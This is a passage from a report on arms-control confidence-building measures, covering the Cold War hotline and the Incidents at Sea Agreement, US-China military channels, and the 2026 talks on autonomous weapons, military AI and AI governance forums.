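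The Conference has not produced a treaty since. Its annual session lasts 24 weeks, so the thirty sessions from 1997 to 2026 total about 720 scheduled weeks. In 1998 it set up a committee to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but the committee met for only a few weeks. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included such negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the negotiations from starting, because a ban on new production would have left India with a larger stock. In most other years the members could not agree on a programme that included negotiations, and in several they set up bodies only for discussion.

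Governments that wanted agreements negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, all outside the Conference. The United States, Russia and China joined none of the three. Leaving a consensus forum let governments finish treaties, but those treaties did not bind the states with the largest armed forces.

Critics say the Conference lets governments be seen supporting a ban on weapons material without risking having to accept one. This suspicion has some basis. The draft treaty that the United States presented in 2006 had no international verification, although many other members wanted it. Pakistan's objection, however, concerned its rivalry with India and would have been the same in any other forum. A majority vote could have started negotiations in 2009, but it could not have stopped Pakistan from producing plutonium.

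## Hotlines and incident agreements: the record of use

The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline and a naval incident agreement in operation through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The American and Chinese militaries set up their own maritime channel in 1998, but it has often failed in the situations it was meant for.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a direct link between their leaders, but the Soviet Union would not separate it from a plan for general disarmament, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. That October, during the Cuban missile crisis, some of the leaders' messages took hours to arrive. The United States then proposed the link again as a separate measure. The two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

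The original hotline connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin. They exchanged coded text over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Officials feared that a telephone would lead to outbursts and mistranslations, whereas text gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour. As test messages, the Americans often sent baseball scores and the Soviets passages of Russian literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

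Nobody outside the two governments knows how often leaders have used the line, because neither has released a full list. The Arms Control Association dates its first use to November 1963, when the Americans reported President Kennedy's assassination. The U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note* identifies the first substantive message as one from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 5 June 1967. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 11 known episodes during the Cold War. Scholars have ready access to the messages from only one of them, the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

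Neither President Johnson nor Soviet Premier Kosygin used the hotline in the three weeks before the Six-Day War of 1967, although Egypt had closed a strait that Israel depended on and Johnson was asking Moscow to help calm the situation. Once the fighting began, the two governments exchanged 20 messages in six days. The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that Soviet forces would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Kosygin, who had not heard about the incident, passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

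Other exchanges went less well. On 6 June Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel, and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet leaders checked with their own ships, learned that the story was false and dropped it from their newspapers. They never told this to the Americans, who kept working to deny the story.

On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless the fighting stopped. He and Johnson exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threats in his replies and reported that Israel was about to halt, though he also ordered the American fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet ships would see it. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon credit the calm American reaction more than the channel, and consider the hotline a poor tool for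 bargaining because it is faster than ordinary diplomacy. A Soviet intelligence officer was told to find out informally how Washington would respond to a Soviet intervention, but he met an American official for lunch too late to help anyone decide.

The *Liberty* message is therefore good evidence that a hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but there is much less evidence that one can change what a government wants. Washington also used the hotline over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, according to the Associated Press, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

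### Rules for two navies

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other, often aggressively. They collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in 1967. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might use their weapons in future (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*). A year later, a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

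The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staff did most of the negotiating in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

The agreement set rules for ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and could not obstruct aircraft taking off from a carrier. Neither side could simulate an attack, shine searchlights at the other's bridge or perform aerobatics over its ships. Captains would use agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each government would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints would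 go through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers from both navies would meet every year to review what had happened. FAS notes that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

The agreement provided no inspectors, but it had little need for them because its rules were specific and the other side was always present when someone broke them. A crew that complained about a searchlight had seen it and could photograph it. The rules therefore come closer to a verified commitment than one would expect without inspectors. At American insistence, the agreement contained no rules for encounters between submarines, the vessels that most depend on concealment.

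According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft but accepted general rules of conduct so that the agreement would be ready for the summit. General rules left more room for argument about whether a pass was too close, and Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2017.

### Did the agreement or détente reduce the incidents?

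Incidents at sea fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which takes the figures from a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon. Other counts are much lower. The historian David Winkler lists just over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies between 1972 and 2016, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review of his book *Incidents at Sea*. That is about seven a year for the three navies combined, so the two counts must use different definitions. Officials nevertheless agreed that incidents had fallen. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, described the number as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

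The early fall in harassment is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because relations were already improving. Détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, produced nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit. But if détente alone explained the fall, harassment should have risen sharply again when relations collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan.

In April 1980 the United States complained that the Soviets had violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement eight times against one ship, the *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow the next month. A Pentagon lawyer argued that postponing it would let the Soviets claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went (Winkler,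 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped, according to the admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet. At the next review the Soviet officers were conciliatory. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes an American delegate's explanation that the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

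This makes it likely that détente helped the two sides sign the agreement and that the agreement then did some good without détente. How much good is unclear, because Soviet captains also became more experienced after the rapid growth of their fleet in the 1960s, and the American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two navies close together, ended. The evidence is also one-sided. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, notes that the book draws on almost every important American participant and virtually no Russian sources.

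The yearly meetings could also deal with disputes the rules did not cover, and one such discussion changed military conduct. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed them. The agreement applied only to the high seas, but the admirals discussed the collision at that summer's review. The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed that such voyages were needlessly provocative and advised his government to back off. In 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States in effect stopped demonstrating it there.

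Incident agreements could not stop pilots whose government wanted them to be provocative. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the US destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The US and Russian navies still held a review of their incidents-at-sea agreement in July 2017.

### The American and Chinese militaries

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for meetings but, unlike the Soviet-American agreement, set no rules for ships or aircraft.

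On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. American diplomats in Beijing struggled for hours to get anyone to take their calls. The ambassador eventually negotiated the crew's release. The consultative mechanism did not discuss the collision until September, at a special meeting in Guam. Griffiths concluded that the mechanism had done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

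China has also suspended talks to show displeasure over unrelated disputes. It did so in 2010, after an American arms sale to Taiwan, and in August 2022, when it cancelled the maritime meetings after the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited the island. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

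The American and Chinese militaries had agreed on Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters in 2014 and added a section on aircraft the next year. The rules are voluntary and provide for an annual assessment of incidents within the consultative mechanism, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*. Encounters in the air still became more dangerous. The Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

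American commanders saw far fewer of these intercepts after President Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. The maritime talks did not resume until April 2024, so a decision by Chinese leaders probably explains the change better than anything the working group did. Because a summit would not have made accidents less common, the drop also suggests that Chinese pilots had been following a policy.

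Meetings have been regular since then. The talks in April 2025 were the first working-level military meeting of President Trump's second term, and another round followed in Hawaii in November, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*. Dang (2026) reported that a working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, the first military contact since Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing that month. The annual meeting was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Officers reviewed how both sides had applied the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027. Public statements describe discussions but provide no evidence that the conduct of ships or aircraft has changed.

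### Why the two channels differed

American and Soviet admirals both commanded fleets that sailed the world's oceans, and both wanted the freedom to do so. Their position resembled the assurance game described earlier, because each was willing to hold back if the other did.

China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States holds that the law of the sea permits it. In June 2023 the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. Many Chinese officials believe that rules making surveillance patrols safer also make them easier to continue, so some danger serves China's purpose as long as it does not lead to war.

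The 1972 Soviet-American agreement also covered the forces that caused the trouble, the two navies. Five Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in March 2009, and only one belonged to the Chinese navy. Two came from civilian government agencies, and two were cargo ships that tried to snag the American ship's equipment. Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the negotiation of the 1998 agreement, cited the use of civilian vessels as one reason to reject a similar agreement with China. He also argued that such an agreement would give the Chinese navy the prestige of an equal. That objection is weaker now, since China had no aircraft carriers in service when he wrote and now has three. His point about civilian vessels still applies. The US Coast Guard attended the November 2025 meeting, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific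 Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025), but China's representatives came from its military.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union also had a narrower private channel in these years, the Standing Consultative Commission. They created it to handle questions about compliance with the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year.

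In 1973 American satellites found new silos at Soviet missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the freeze on launchers. The Soviet delegates said they were protected control posts, and further satellite pictures eventually persuaded the Americans. The Soviets complained that shelters American crews had put up over missile silos during building work blocked the view from space. The United States first defended the shelters and then made them much smaller. When the Americans asked why a Soviet air-defence radar had been tracking long-range missiles in tests, the tracking soon stopped.

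Like the joint commissions that Fortna studied, this commission could check an accusation against an agreed text. The European query procedure of 2022 had no agreed limit to check against, so Russia could deny any notable activity without contradicting one.

The commission did not resolve the most serious case. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, and this one was deep in the interior. Soviet delegates insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, complained that the commission had become a carpet under which Moscow swept its violations. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989, after the leadership had changed its policy, and the government then dismantled the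 radar. The commission could clear up ambiguous conduct but not make a government give up a deliberate violation, though it did help keep the accusation specific until Moscow was ready to concede.

### The 2015 cyber understanding

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for requests that had stalled. The agreement had no inspectors, but private security firms could see some of what happened because they investigated break-ins at their customers.

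Their first findings seemed to conflict. CrowdStrike, an American firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to China had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. FireEye, also American, reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being Chinese had fallen by about 90% in two years. Both could be right, because CrowdStrike described attempts over a few weeks and FireEye counted successes over a much longer period.

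The decline in Chinese intrusions that FireEye recorded began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By then the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption. Washington also threatened sanctions in the summer of 2015. The understanding may have confirmed a change that these pressures had already started.

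The agreement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency accused China of going well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the trade war had damaged relations, so the promise broke down when it was no longer convenient to keep.

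The firms' evidence was useful but left the main question open. They could count only the intrusions they detected, so better-concealed hacking would look like restraint. The promise also depended on whether a stolen design was meant for an army or a company, which the firms could not easily tell, whereas a sailor can report a searchlight without knowing why the other captain switched it on.

### Who answers, and what it costs them

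Even when both governments want to avoid an accident, each needs someone with the authority to reply. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the 1972 agreement succeeded partly because it was managed by naval officers, some of whom might have to enforce its rules at sea. In 1967 the hotline reached the top Soviet leaders but could not make the officials below them work faster. On the night of 5 June the leaders settled their position and adjourned at about three in the morning. Kosygin's message went out some ten hours later, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations was waiting for instructions.

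Practice in calm periods also matters. Since 1988 the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require, so staff on both sides became used to sending and answering routine messages. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for computer incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through them about Russian interference in the American election. South Korea and China set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008 but, according to the Arms Control Association, have used them only a handful of times and have never tested them in a simulated crisis.

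Hotlines most often go unanswered for political reasons. North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not pick up again for almost two years. Refusing a call is an easy and visible way for a government to show anger. Answering can also have personal drawbacks for an official. The United States sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018, and he declined to meet Austin in Singapore in 2023 while the sanctions remained in force.

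In 1980 the Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion of Afghanistan by refusing the sightseeing trips in Moscow, though they still attended the naval review talks there. The Soviet officers, slightly offended, pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviets had toured New York during their 1979 visit, but when they came to Washington in 1981, their hosts took them to a home and garden store in Virginia. The professional talks continued throughout.

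In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement on the agreement gave few details. Either government could suspend these lines in protest unless both agree to keep them open during disputes over Taiwan or trade.

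## Multilateral talks on AI and autonomous weapons

In May 2014, officials met in Geneva for the first time to discuss autonomous weapons. Governments now discuss AI in several overlapping series of meetings, some on weapons and some on civilian uses. None of these meetings has yet produced a verifiable limit.

| Forum or text | Mandate | Decision rule | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Draft an instrument by 2028, legal status undecided | Consensus of 128 states | Agreed elements and a new mandate, autumn 2026 |
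| REAIM summits | Principles for military AI | Each government chooses whether to sign | A text with 35 signatories, February 2026 |
| US-led Political Declaration | National measures for military AI | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Ten voluntary measures; 58 endorsements by late 2024 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Exchange of views on civilian AI | No binding decisions; the co-chairs write a summary | First session, July 2026 |
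| AI summits | Safety at first, later economic benefits too | Governments and companies choose whether to sign | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |

### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It does not have to use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a remote operator chooses the target. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

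The treaty's members held three informal meetings of experts and in 2016 set up a regular expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. By the Review Conference of December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States suggested spending two years on a code of conduct, which few others wanted. The conference settled for ten days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

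In 2023 the group received a more exact mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Elements are parts of an instrument, such as a definition or a rule on human control, and the instrument could be anything from a treaty to a political statement. This let governments work on the content before deciding whether it would bind them.

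The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as delegates found wording they could accept. One version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came with a warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did. The same rule left the Middle Eastern drafts of the 1990s unused. It worked better in Geneva, where the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The delegates had to stop the clock, as at Stockholm in 1986, and actually finished early the next morning.

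In den Bosch said the result had five parts, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They define the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement and control so that an attack complies with the law, list ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and cover responsibility when something goes wrong. He mentioned no inspections or compulsory exchanges of data. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. This is the worry Coe and Vaynman described, applied to software.

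The group cut a good deal of text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, ethics and the design of weapons disappeared because Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. According to a Washington Post investigation, relayed for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the cuts came on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. One deleted clause would have had a human review AI-identified targets before a strike.

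Several of the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but by late September his government had not published the update. American diplomats may have been trying to avoid an international text that held the Pentagon to rules it was about to change, although nobody outside the government could yet compare the two versions of the directive.

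### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The November conference had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the conference on its opening day in a dispute over observers' rights. Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the delegates never reached their review of how states were carrying out the existing convention.

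*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the successive wordings. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". After several concessions this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The Russian head of delegation had reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

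The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The final mandate instead has states "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group has two years to do this and to recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

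The United States was less hostile to the talks than the outcome might suggest. At the preparatory meeting in September, the US delegate praised the new definition and asked for more sessions each year, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure that would be useful on its own. But Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules.

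Russia's delegate was blunter, telling the same meeting that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and thought moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. India also preferred further deliberation. China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not mention a treaty.

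Around 100 countries wanted binding rules. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the disputes that remained after the experts' final week. Panama doubted that a group with that mandate would be worth its cost and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings.

Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity. Before the September session, the ICRC (2026) had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge can become a lawful target through its use, which is harder for a machine to judge. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.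 She said a binding instrument was still possible.

### Convergence or delay?

Optimists can point out that governments gave the Geneva group a mandate in 2021 to discuss possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to draft the instrument itself. The United States and Russia have also accepted a definition that the group had been unable to agree on for years. If Washington or Moscow changed its policy on autonomous weapons, the group would have material ready to work from, as the delegates at Stockholm did in 1986.

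The wording is less encouraging, since "elaborate", the verb that replaced "negotiate", was already in the 2021 mandate. Growth in support is also hard to measure because the counts cover different questions. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries for new law in 2021 and 76 for moving to negotiations in September 2026, but its *UN* (2025) put support for a treaty at more than 120. A government can favour a treaty in principle without backing a particular draft. In October 2026, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for negotiating "an instrument", a word broad enough for governments with quite different aims.

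Most of the states with the most to give up did not change their positions. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules in both 2021 and 2026, and Russia's delegate said in September that its position on regulation was unchanged. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, saw some momentum that spring but noted that the consensus rule lets individual great powers block decisions, and that these powers seem to put military advantage and status first.

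Meanwhile, armies have begun to use autonomous weapons, though outsiders can't tell how widely. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had attacked this way. According to the Associated Press, even campaigners say states have deployed drones that strike independently in only some instances. Public information about an attack often doesn't show how much a human was involved, because a drone looks much the same whether or not someone approved its target.

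Delay still makes agreement harder. An army gives up little by accepting a ban before it has bought the weapons and trained with them, but much more afterwards. The same ban therefore becomes deeper each year, in the sense that Downs and his colleagues used the term.

The forum may not have caused the delay. A treaty that included Russia and the United States was not possible in 2021 or in 2026. Willing states could probably have agreed on one outside the convention, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions suggest, and Human Rights Watch was recommending that route in 2021. Many governments chose to stay, including some that wanted a treaty. South Africa asked in September for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the subject elsewhere, because the convention includes the major military powers. For governments that wanted a treaty but stayed, the forum has probably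 postponed one. It offers the chance of a wider treaty, but two of the most important participants have twice refused to begin negotiating it.

A binding treaty would not necessarily be a verified one, though supporters often write as if a binding text would settle the matter. The convention's existing protocols have no inspectors. The supporters' best precedent is the 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which governments agreed to before armies had deployed such weapons widely and have apparently obeyed. It suggests that an early legal ban can work without inspections. But blinding lasers were a narrow category of modest military value, whereas a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio link is very useful in a war like Ukraine's.

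So far, governments have converged only on vocabulary. A shared definition and an agreed principle of human judgement could help a later negotiation, but as far as outsiders can tell, they have not stopped any government from building or using a weapon.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

AI also helps officers choose targets, sort intelligence and plan operations, and these uses fall outside the Geneva talks if a human makes the final decision. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits to discuss them, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, held in The Hague in February 2023 without Russia, ended with a short call to action endorsed by about 60 governments, including the United States and China.

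The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries signed it, including the United States but not China, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The organisers moved the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, SIPRI notes. It was held in La Coruña, Spain, and aimed to turn the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 governments there signed the resulting Pathways to Action, and the United States and China both declined.

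Signatures fell by almost half as the texts moved from principles to practice, which is what Downs and his colleagues would expect. But Pathways to Action was still voluntary, and the new US administration generally disliked international rules on AI, which may explain the American refusal better than anything in the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. If he was right, another summit won't help much by itself.

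The American alternative was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department announced at the Hague summit and revised that November. Governments that endorse it promise to take ten measures at home, including legal reviews of weapons, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, staff training, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also committed states to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this in the revision. By late November 2024 it listed 58 endorsing states, which did not include China or Russia.

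The endorsers met at the University of Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, but there is much less evidence that they changed their armies' conduct. The declaration calls for them to publish "appropriate" information and lets them decide what is appropriate, so outsiders can't tell whether a government introduced a new legal review, already had one or did nothing. The United States, which has the most visible rules, issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, long before it asked other countries to promise similar ones.

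The United Nations has also begun to discuss military AI. After a General Assembly resolution of December 2025, it held an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States was among the countries that stayed away. In September, it praised the autonomous weapons talks as a forum that could produce results. One difference is that the United States can veto the result of those talks, while the General Assembly decides by majority.

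### The UN Global Dialogue

The largest of the new forums, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, excludes military uses of AI under the resolution that created it, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it is meant for all governments, together with companies, scholars and campaigners, to share practices and discuss cooperation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reported that the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

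Under the resolution, the two co-chairs summarize each session of the Dialogue, and governments do not negotiate a text or make commitments. The co-chairs in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments are to look for common understandings later, as part of a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence about AI. The report is supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending any. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The previous September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected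 efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

China has supported a central role for the United Nations and in 2025 proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. With Zambia, it also started a group of friendly states that promotes help for countries with little AI capacity. China gives up little by taking this position, since the Dialogue cannot limit its laboratories, and the position appeals to many governments that feel left out of Western forums. The United States loses some influence by opposing these bodies, but it has consistently opposed what they might become.

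EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, sets out the case that dialogue can be a form of governance. Until now, rules on AI have come from national governments and from exclusive clubs such as the G7. A forum open to every state lets them compare these rules, argue about them and make some compatible. The blog identifies access to AI technology as the most promising subject, which came up repeatedly and could lead to actual commitments. Governments often adjust their laws after seeing what others have done, even without a treaty. The scientific panel might also help in the way Haas described, if officials who disagree about policy come to accept the same account of the risks.

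According to the blog, the written statements contained very little on any forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Governments also lacked a common starting point on rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while those of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights. A two-day meeting would also leave little time for replies, since five-minute speeches from 170 states would take 14 hours.

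If governance means influencing what governments do, a dialogue can count as governance, but there has to be evidence of that influence. One session is too few to judge the Dialogue. A fair test by 2028 would be whether any government has changed a law, funded access to computing or adopted a common standard and can trace this to the Dialogue. Because the Dialogue excludes military matters, it can do little about the security problems that confidence-building measures address.

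### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the risk of serious harm from the most advanced models. Later hosts widened the subject and changed the name. The Paris "Action Summit" of February 2025 focused much more on investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. At the New Delhi "Impact Summit" in February 2026, close to 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration largely about access and economic benefits.

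The summits had some effects that outlasted the declarations. Britain founded a government institute to test advanced models, the United States soon had one too, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Several governments then formed a network of such institutes, which has run joint tests but does not include China. The Bletchley participants also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which now appears regularly. Unlike a declaration, an institute with staff and access to models can gather new information, but it depends on companies' continued willingness to grant that access.

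The summits' clearest promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

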